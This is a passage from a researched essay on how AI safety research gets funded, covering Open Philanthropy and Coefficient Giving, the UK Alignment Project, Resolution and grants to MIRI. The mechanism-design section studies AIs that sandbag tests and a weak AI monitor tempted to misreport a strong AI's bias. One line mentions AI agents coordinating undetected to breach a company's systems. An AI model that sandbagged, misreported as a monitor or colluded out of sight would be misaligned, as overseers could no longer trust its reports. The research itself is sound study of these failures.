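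The call also drew criticism from outside conceptual research. Commenting on Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro's *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* (2025), a copy of the guide that they posted for discussion, one researcher was sad to see "so little emphasis" on alignment itself, in the sense of building a system that does what its developer intended. The commenter counted only one area directly about this, apart from the moonshots, from which they did not expect much, and saw nearly everything else as evaluation or basic science that might prove useful later. An outsider had made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through an earlier call on that subject. Funding for everything else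 had fallen from about $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The shares are rough, because the author spent only a few hours on the count and sorted most grants by name alone, but they suggest that a single call can greatly change how a funder's money is divided.

The commenter on the guide wanted more work on debate and on MONA, a training method in which an overseer approves a system's individual steps so that the system does not learn to pursue results many steps ahead. They admitted that much of this work needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, suits large laboratories better than universities, and yields fewer papers per dollar. The work is all empirical, and much of it is narrow alignment work. A preference for quick, cheap projects can therefore disadvantage difficult experiments as well as philosophy.

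Another commenter disagreed about where more work was needed, arguing that companies will probably find and use a technique anyway if it improves a product, and may ignore it if it doesn't, because the safety benefit is hard to prove. This commenter therefore preferred projects closer to the moonshots. Raemon made much the same argument against working on legible problems. After a long exchange, the commenter admitted to being at least somewhat wrong, and the two agreed that the call had left out some promising work on debate.

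### Whether more expert staff would change the list

The funder cited both its evaluators' lack of expertise and the intractability of some subjects as reasons for its high bar. Hiring experts could help with the first problem, but they would only reject proposals on an intractable subject more confidently. The two reasons are hard to separate, because people who can't tell a useful proposal from an off-target one are badly placed to judge whether a subject has made progress. But the staff consulted technical advisers when they drew up the list, so the judgement was not theirs alone.

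Mendel's appointment is the best available test of whether a grantmaker's expertise affects what gets funded. He writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he had been a researcher who spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas". A fellow grantmaker commented that without him the funder would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had improved those sections of the guide, which attracted better proposals. He could evaluate proposals in these areas faster than his colleague and felt more comfortable defending them to others, so the team made more grants on a wider range of topics. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size because nobody on the staff knew them well.

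This is good evidence that one evaluator's knowledge can change what a funder pays for, though it comes from a recruitment post, so both writers had a reason to stress what a new colleague could achieve. The areas that grew were interpretability, where researchers can run experiments, and theory, where they can check proofs. An evaluator with a background in ethics might recognise more good proposals on moral disagreement, but would still have no agreed measure to cite when defending a grant to colleagues.

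Mendel also explains that grantmakers seek out proposals as well as judging them. The researcher Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for work on formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. They later founded a company, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. A good grantmaker can create a project that no applicant had proposed, but only in a field where the grantmaker knows what a larger version would look like.

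A critic who had three calls with the funder also blamed a lack of expertise, but of a different kind. In a comment on Mendel's post, the critic wrote that the organisation was able to fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers, with Mendel a partial exception, lacked technical models of what those parts are. The critic suggested that this was due to ordinary inertia and awkward conversations. Most people who talk to a grantmaker want money, which makes it hard for them to teach the grantmaker anything, and many who understand the hard problems are bad at stating the case for empirical work in terms its supporters would accept.

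The critic guessed that a single grantmaker with the right understanding would roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. This assumes that the critic is right about which problems are hard, and theorists list different ones. Someone hired for holding one of these views would also bring its blind spots. The critic had sent the funder about ten names, and reported that many of these people did not want to give up research and were more interested in regranting, which they could do alongside their current work.

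Few people who have spent years on hard conceptual questions are likely to become grantmakers. Mendel says the team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and that most such people want to stay in research. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* advises against the job for anyone who prefers to "curl up with a problem until it's been solved", which is roughly the temperament Wentworth wants the field to recruit. The funder now also trains junior grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of one of the programme's mentor streams, lists co-authorship of relevant papers, earlier mentorship programmes and work at a technical safety organisation among the backgrounds the mentors look for, though they consider these slightly less important for generalists. If most recruits still have this background, the people who judge the next round of proposals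 will have learned the field through its measurable projects.

### Budgets, the grantmaker shortage and what came of the call

The funder's budgets have grown quickly since the call, but the published figures differ in what they cover. Mendel's figures are for grants made by the technical safety team, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) combines technical safety, security and field-building. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a comparison of funders, covers all the funder's AI safety giving and also lists 226 grants in 2025 and 70 full-time staff.

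| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety team | $40 million | Over $140 million | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| All AI safety giving | – | $400 million | $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a separate figure of over $1 billion, which covers all the causes the organisation supported in 2025, including those unrelated to AI. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017.

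The technical team had too few staff for the money on offer. When Mendel wrote in November 2025, it had three grant investigators, or one for every $45 million or more that year. The funder wanted to hire three or four more but doubted it would find enough good candidates. Coefficient Giving said staff time was still the main limit in 2026.

In May 2026 the funder advertised for more staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by the leader of one of its AI teams. The post said that a new grantmaker was expected to move over $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Some outsiders found this shortage hard to believe. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each. He added that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing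 Fund, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars, and asked why the larger funder couldn't do the same if this works.

The post's author answered that an organisation may have room for more money and still fall below the funder's standard, or be waiting for renewal. Most of the new staff time, at least on the author's team, would go into deciding what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it. This takes far longer per dollar than responding to applications, and the funder had closed one of its calls for proposals to make time for it. Grantmakers' own views of the field matter even more when they choose the gaps themselves than when they read applications. The author mentioned "AI character" as one area for new strategy work, which is close to the question of what values an AI system should have. This shows that the funder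 can consider such questions when someone on its staff takes them up.

There may also be a shortage of good projects. Favaloro, one of the three staff who announced the 2025 call, accepted that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical safety funding. But when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised to find few that were excellent and "shovel-ready". This is evidence against a large backlog of fundable work awaiting review. It is weaker evidence about conceptual research, because such research is seldom shovel-ready and the team said it might not recognise good work of this kind.

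Since the call, the funder has made it easier for one convinced person to get a grant approved. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also backed theory on a much larger scale, with $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and a first $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Established empirical groups have grown too. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years on the recommendation of Mendel and a colleague.

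The funder does not seem to have issued another technical call like the 2025 one. UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice for staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, advertised a Coefficient Giving programme for "capacity building", which means enlarging the field and its talent. Trainees in the funder's MATS stream may write a section of a future call, so another is at least possible. Meanwhile, the funder has launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations.

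It is also hard to find out what the 2025 call paid for. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, published a list of recipients after an earlier call. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists them by research direction and accounts for $16.6 million awarded in April 2022. There appears to be no such list for 2025. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many people applied in the three areas with a high bar, how many of them got a grant, or whether anyone used a planning grant to turn a vague idea into a funded project.

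## The UK Alignment Project and money for mathematical theory

Open Philanthropy's staff told applicants in 2025 that they preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question. If most funders share this preference, formal theory should be hard to fund anywhere. But if funders mainly want work that experts can check, theory should get funded wherever the funder has the right experts, while conceptual research should still be hard to fund. The UK Alignment Project, a British government fund, offers a way to test these explanations because its staff set out to attract mathematicians, economists and computer scientists who had never worked on alignment.

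The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's notice, *The Alignment Project*, gave the typical range of awards as £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those (59%), with an average grant of about £450,000.

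### Two goals and a list of disciplines

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the fund's scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try to. Both are about preventing harm and leave open who decides what counts as harmful. Someone with a method for stopping a robot from sabotaging a hospital could apply under either question, but Szabo and Modgil, who want to know which room the robot should enter first, would have to argue that their question is within the fund's scope.

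The institute arranged its research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. They include information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires), economic and game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, and practical work on AI control. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. Its staff also admitted that, because they and their collaborators had worked on debate and scalable oversight, many of the alignment questions concern those subjects.

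Open Philanthropy's evaluators also favoured the kinds of work they knew, but their expertise differed from that of the UK fund's advisers. Two of the UK fund's seven advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, explained their support to UK AISI by praising research that seeks "provable guarantees" of alignment. The others include machine-learning researchers and a psychologist, but none is listed with a post in philosophy.

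### What an applicant had to promise

Applicants had 500 words to describe the problem, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria. Applicants had to pass all of them, so a very original idea could not make up for a vague plan. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each criterion would affect research on values.

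| Criterion | What reviewers looked for | Likely difficulty for value-specification research |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's objectives | Neither goal asks what an AI system should value |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, a method, expected outcomes, a realistic timeline | The most useful outcome may be a better question |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement | Little or none |
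| Actionability | Clear, tangible outputs and a route to practical use | A paper counts, but companies may not know how to apply it |
| Team capability | Relevant expertise and a track record | Alignment experts may not know how to read a record in ethics |

When applicants asked whether the fund preferred theoretical or empirical studies, UK AISI answered "No preference; both are viable" in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It accepted research papers as deliverables and also welcomed non-technical applications that fitted its priorities.

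The payment rules were less flexible. The fund recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and normally paid monthly in arrears, after teams reported on agreed milestones. If a team could not finish and had no valid reason, the funders might stop paying or ask for some of the money back. Kosoy and Pathak could have offered a weaker bound as a milestone on the way to their theorem. Wentworth's Alice could have lost money unless the funders accepted being stuck as a valid reason.

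The speed of the first review may also have favoured projects that were easy to assess. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results of that review. If the institute kept to it, reviewers assessed more than a hundred applications a day. Shortlisted applicants then had three or four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped them clarify their objectives, methods and budget, before a separate panel judged the result. This help can make a vague proposal easier to judge, but only if the proposal has already passed the first review. The 700 or so applicants rejected at that stage received no individual feedback, so a philosopher among them would not know whether reviewers had objected to the subject or the plan.

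The fund did little for beginners. The institute warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field, and most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. Grants could pay the salaries of students and postdoctoral researchers but not for training, because the institute expected teams to have the skills already. The fund therefore gives little support to the skill-building claim.

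### A theorem about a monitor that might lie

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to apply mechanism design to alignment. Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with finding rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people pursuing their own interests to produce the result the designer wants. It falls within one of the fund's research areas, introduced in UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025).

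Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI agent whose preferences and abilities are unknown. They assume that a capable agent can deliberately do badly on a test ("sandbagging"), but that a weak agent can't pretend to be capable. In their simplified model, if more capable agents are also less biased, a designer can use test results to decide what an agent may do, and get an outcome as good as if its abilities and bias were known. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions, whatever its test results.

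Another of their results concerns a weak AI that supervises a strong one. Let θ be the right action in some situation, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a be the action the strong AI takes. The human loses (a − θ)². The strong AI has a bias b, so its own loss is (a − θ − b)², and if left alone it chooses θ + b. The designer can correct this with a reward of −2ra, where r is an estimate of the bias. The strong AI then maximises

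−(a − θ − b)² − 2ra

and its best choice is a = θ + b − r. If the estimate is right, it takes the right action.

The designer doesn't know b, but the weak AI does, perhaps from reading the strong AI's reasoning. The weak AI also has its own bias, w. Suppose b is 0.3 and w is 0.1. If the weak AI honestly reports 0.3, the strong AI chooses θ, which gives the weak AI a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. If it reports 0.2 instead, the strong AI keeps a bias of 0.1, which matches the weak AI's own bias and reduces its loss to zero.

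Bergemann and colleagues remove this temptation by allowing two extreme actions far outside the normal range, for example 1.8 and −0.8. They set the rewards so that the strong AI takes one of them only when its remaining bias pushes its preferred action below 0 or above 1. After an honest report this never happens. After the false report of 0.2, it happens whenever θ is above 0.9, or one time in ten, and the weak AI's average loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.056. The weak AI therefore does best by reporting honestly. They prove that this works for every bias the weak AI might have, provided the human knows an upper limit on that bias and makes the extreme actions extreme enough. Nobody lies in the proof, so the extreme actions are never taken, but the threat would be alarming in a hospital, where a monitor could trigger one through an honest mistake.

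Economists can judge this work quickly because it comes with proofs and can be compared with an older literature. One of the main theorems generalises a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet. A scheme's result can also be measured against the best the human could have achieved with full knowledge of the AI. The draft appeared on 2 September 2026, a little over six months after the institute announced the grants. Within days, Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows* had connected it to a recent case in which AI agents coordinated undetected and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A theory project can evidently get feedback about as quickly as many experiments do.

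It is harder to say whether real AI systems resemble the agents in the model. Bergemann and colleagues call their example "certainly oversimplified" and hope it will lead to more serious empirical work. Their framework is also static, so it does not yet cover how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, which is one of the things the funded project aims to study.

The theory takes the human's payoff as an input. Before the theorem could help with Szabo and Modgil's robot, someone would have to specify how much the patient and the insulin are worth, which is the question Szabo and Modgil are asking. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about another economic approach, defends this starting point, granting that the question of human values is important but arguing that beginning there can obscure a more fundamental technical problem. This division of labour is reasonable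 as long as someone also works on the question of human values.

### Which kinds of project won

UK AISI describes three of its grants in detail. Sorting them by main product gives a rough picture of the portfolio:

- **Formal theory:** Bergemann and Morris's project.
- **Mostly empirical, with a theoretical basis:** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn.
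- **Mostly empirical, with a conceptual basis:** LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

None of the three projects is mainly conceptual, and none is about what an AI system should value. But the institute picked them to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they don't show how many of the 60 projects are of either kind, and some of the other 57 could be about value specification. There is clearer evidence that the institute funded theory, because it lists mathematics, learning theory and economics among the fields it funded.

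OpenAI wanted its contribution to support a wider range of ideas. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that teams outside the large laboratories should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", partly because today's dominant methods may stop working. But OpenAI funded more of the projects that had already passed expert review, without changing the selection process, so any conceptual project it supported had to meet the same five criteria as the rest.

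Another British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 in its *Mathematics for Safe AI*. One aims to formalise and mitigate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story. A funder that can't judge progress on a vague problem may still pay someone to make the problem precise.

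The UK fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

### Resolution and the case for checkable theory

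In 2026 Coefficient Giving, which had preferred experiments a year earlier, made the largest grant for theory: $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been UK AISI's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety, and it is more than four times the size of the whole UK fund. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

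Resolution wants reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can control. One such reason is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training time and data are large enough. Resolution plans to prove this under simplifying assumptions, and does not expect to prove it for real neural networks. It then plans to run experiments and adjust training practice to meet those assumptions as closely as possible. Other researchers will work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The founders call all of these projects bets that could fail. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

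Resolution's founders also plan to have AI systems do much of the research. They note that frontier models can now produce new mathematics, and mention that one recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Automated research can also generate a lot of apparent progress, and somebody has to check which of it is real. The founders think theory makes this easier, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They don't claim that a proof is enough, because their theoretical models will be simplified and experiments can still expose a bad assumption. But they do argue for funding theory because people and machines can check it, and Coefficient Giving backed that argument with more money than it had ever given to an AI safety organisation.

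The grant fits the idea that funders favour work that can be checked, whether or not it is experimental, but it is not independent of the British evidence, because the same small group helped to persuade both funders. Irving's former team at UK AISI ran the Alignment Project, and several of its researchers have joined Resolution. Resolution also plans a good deal of experimental work, so the $160 million is not all for mathematics.

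Resolution's list of promising areas includes agent foundations, for which Open Philanthropy had set a high bar in 2025. This may make it easier for established researchers in the subject to get paid, but it may not help beginners, because Resolution has no current plans to hire people who need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for everyone else, and they have asked for ideas on how to avoid this.

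### Thirty mathematicians and the choice of definitions

Coefficient Giving moved even faster for Jacob Tsimerman, approving an initial $10 million for his institute 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will develop ways to quantify the risks of AI. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers.

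The institute had no results for the funder to check in those 12 days, but the funder could see Tsimerman's record, and a Fields Medal is about as easy to judge as a record gets. Formal theory's second advantage over conceptual work is that experts can check theorems, and over the years their verdicts build reputations that a grantmaker can use without understanding the mathematics. Moral philosophers have reputations too, but their peers agree less about which arguments succeeded.

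It is less clear whether mathematical skill transfers to alignment. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter described many of the problems in agent foundations as either ill-defined or intractable. The commenter thought progress was possible, but only if someone first formalised a problem in a way that made it tractable and kept it relevant to AI. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these questions agreed.

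That first step is conceptual research. Resolution's founders similarly suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say AI models don't yet match the best human researchers at this kind of judgement. As models do more of the proving, choosing what to prove will probably become a larger share of the work left for people. A proof checker can't tell whether a definition of "safe" or "harmful" is the right one, so reviewers still have to judge an argument.

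Another participant, who had spent years on the foundations of agency, doubted that it was feasible to point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In this participant's experience, few people are willing to spend years on an unresolved question. If that is right, 30 professors on a one-semester visit will mostly work on problems that others have already made precise.

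## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, employed people who spent years on unresolved questions in agent foundations. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years its staff mostly wrote and organised events about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded it four general grants totalling about $14.6 million, even though the funder's staff said from the start that they found the research especially difficult to evaluate.

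### A market in mathematical statements

MIRI's best-known result of those years is about uncertainty in mathematics. Probability theory works well for a coin toss that nobody has seen but badly for a distant digit of π, because logic already fixes the digit and the theory's ideal reasoner would have to know it. Real reasoners don't have time to finish the calculation, so they need a sensible degree of confidence in each possible answer without it.

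In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 20 cents means a probability of 20%. Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. If sevens turn up about one time in ten and nobody has a fast way to predict them, a trader can sell one share for each digit at 20 cents and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them. The trader makes an average of 10 cents a share, or about $1,000 over 10,000 digits, and the profit grows without limit as trading continues.

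A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices never allow unlimited profits to a trader who uses a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy and can lose only a limited amount. Its price for the sevens must therefore settle near 10 cents. If the digits had a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader would exploit it until the prices followed the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that many other desirable properties follow from the condition. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and most of its guarantees apply only after an unspecified and possibly enormous amount of time.

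MIRI did not expect anyone to build an AI system this way. Its researchers wanted what they called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. They believed that developers could not reliably aim a very capable system at a goal until someone could say clearly what reasoning under such limits should look like. Experts can check the theorems from such a project, but its main product is a clearer concept, and a funder has to judge whether anyone will ever need it.

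### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best results of the previous 18 months, in a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what an additional researcher would contribute. The technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

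The academic reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and, separately, whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI. This division was sensible because a professor of learning theory can assess a proof without having a view on superintelligence.

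Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That now looks much more likely than it did then, because AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning.

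The published reviews vary more than this verdict suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an enthusiastic review of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They studied a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's theorems prevent a logical system from proving its own consistency, but Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that stacks such systems so that each can check the one below it. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

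Another paper dealt with predictions whose outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The second estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument correctly. The first reviewer knew of no other work on unlimited delays and saw little earlier work to build on. The second listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and pointed out that one of them already covered some cases with unlimited delays. A funder can't settle whether a problem is new by hiring one specialist, because another may disagree.

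The review was most effective at checking the proofs. The slower reviewer found gaps in a central step but suspected that the result could be saved. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, admitted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that a colleague had published clarifications.

Elsewhere, Soares and the reviewers used different standards. Two reviewers of the paper "Inductive Coherence" objected that its algorithm was hopelessly slow. Soares was comparing it with older ideal methods that no computer could run even with unlimited time, so by his standard it was progress.

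Soares had written down his predictions before the reviews arrived. He thought "meh" was the most likely verdict from outsiders on three of the four papers, with probabilities between 57% and 65%. He was right about the general tone but wrong on two details. The Fallenstein and Kumar paper got a good outside review, which he had given only a 10% chance, and someone called the paper on delays incorrect, which he had said would quite surprise him.

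He also argued that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was very compelling alone. MIRI cared about them because the obvious ways of achieving their two aims conflicted, and trying to achieve both had led to logical induction. The outside reviewers judged the two papers without seeing that result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Theory is hard to judge by its intermediate steps, and MIRI's request for confidentiality made it harder here.

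Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its staff were unsure of their verdict, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic. They credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was working on it. They also expected the grant to bring more people and more varied approaches into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time the review had taken.

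Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the sum partly to signal qualified support. To renew the grant after two years, they would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, impressive results from a newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. MIRI could meet the first condition by doing more useful research or by making the same research easier to evaluate.

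### One enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy renewed its support after one year with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains the grant mainly by citing a single review. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, who was also interested in AI safety, had read MIRI's logical induction work and was very positive about it. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

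One enthusiastic reader can reasonably outweigh a dozen lukewarm ones. Suppose that a leading expert is enthusiastic about one in ten good theory programmes and one in a hundred poor ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a programme is good should drop to about 24% after twelve lukewarm verdicts. One enthusiastic verdict then raises the estimate to about 76%. The result depends heavily on how often leading experts are enthusiastic about poor programmes. If the rate is one in twenty, the same thirteen verdicts leave the estimate at about 51%.

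Open Philanthropy itself was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It said only that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable research was now much more robust, and it added that it would not generally make such a grant on one review alone. The theorems did help MIRI, because they gave an outside expert something definite to admire. A philosopher with a new argument about whose values an AI system should follow would find it harder to win over a machine-learning researcher in this way.

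### More money, less to read

In November 2018 MIRI made its work harder to judge by keeping most new results inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares (2018) announced the policy in *2018 Update*. He feared that an advance in understanding might also help people build more capable AI. He also saw little use in publishing half-formed ideas, and researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people and get scientific feedback. He also expected fundraising to become harder, because donors would have less evidence that the work deserved support.

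The policy mainly covered a new programme MIRI had begun in 2017. Its staff were building software to test their intuitions quickly, and they hoped to find new foundations for AI systems that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares said that good engineers could now contribute, whereas earlier progress had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The programme gave MIRI faster feedback on its ideas, but outsiders could not see the results.

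Open Philanthropy's grants grew anyway.

| Year | Grant | Period | Main basis for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Reviews of five results, plus MIRI's wider influence |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | An expert's praise for logical induction; aim of covering about half the budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of the same committee's votes |

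The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 award its largest to date and expected it, with the rest of the 2019 money, to cover about 60% of its budget for two years.

Open Philanthropy had changed how it judged grants by then. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted advisers who read material from several organisations, discussed the organisations, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. If three members proposed grants of $0, $1 million and $8 million, the average would be $3 million, even though a majority would refuse anything above $1 million. One member who strongly supports a controversial grantee can therefore keep it well funded.

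The committee compared whole organisations, and its published procedure did not include technical reviews like those of 2016. Open Philanthropy's staff said in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that they saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and Open Philanthropy repeated this in 2020. It acknowledged that under this arrangement it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it would like, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It ended the committee in February 2022.

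These grants fit poorly with a simple version of the structural-bias claim, since the largest followed MIRI's decision to publish less. But Open Philanthropy had known MIRI's leaders for years, regarded them as sharing its values, and may have seen private material. It had come to rely on trust in the people rather than judgement of their projects, and a new group with the same questions would not have had that trust.

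### From slow progress to policy

Eight months after the largest grant, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes a blunter summary of the update by Soares, who wrote that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

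This was the private, software-based programme, not agent foundations as a whole. MIRI picked out two pieces of public theory as its most interesting written work that year. One was infra-Bayesianism, a line of work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that includes Kosoy and Pathak's theorem on robust bandits. A draft by Kosoy had also been among the five results in the 2016 review, where it received very mixed reports. Part of the agenda became easier to evaluate about ten years after that draft.

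The institute's leaders had meanwhile lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), they made public communication and policy change the top priority. They had become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. They still promised to support various technical programmes, but the agent foundations team no longer existed by the end of the summer.

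In August 2024, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been unemployed for just over a month. The discussions leading to that decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not found funding but was mostly going back to research anyway.

There seems to be no public account of where all the team's members went or who pays them now. There have been more possible sources of funding since 2024. Resolution lists agent foundations among its promising areas, and this kind of work sometimes wins prizes, but neither fact shows that a particular former MIRI researcher has a salary.

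MIRI still had to persuade donors. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one commenter asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations, and hoped for concrete answers. They added that groups seeking money from effectiveness-minded donors normally have to put some work into answering such questions.

### Was it the questions or the institute?

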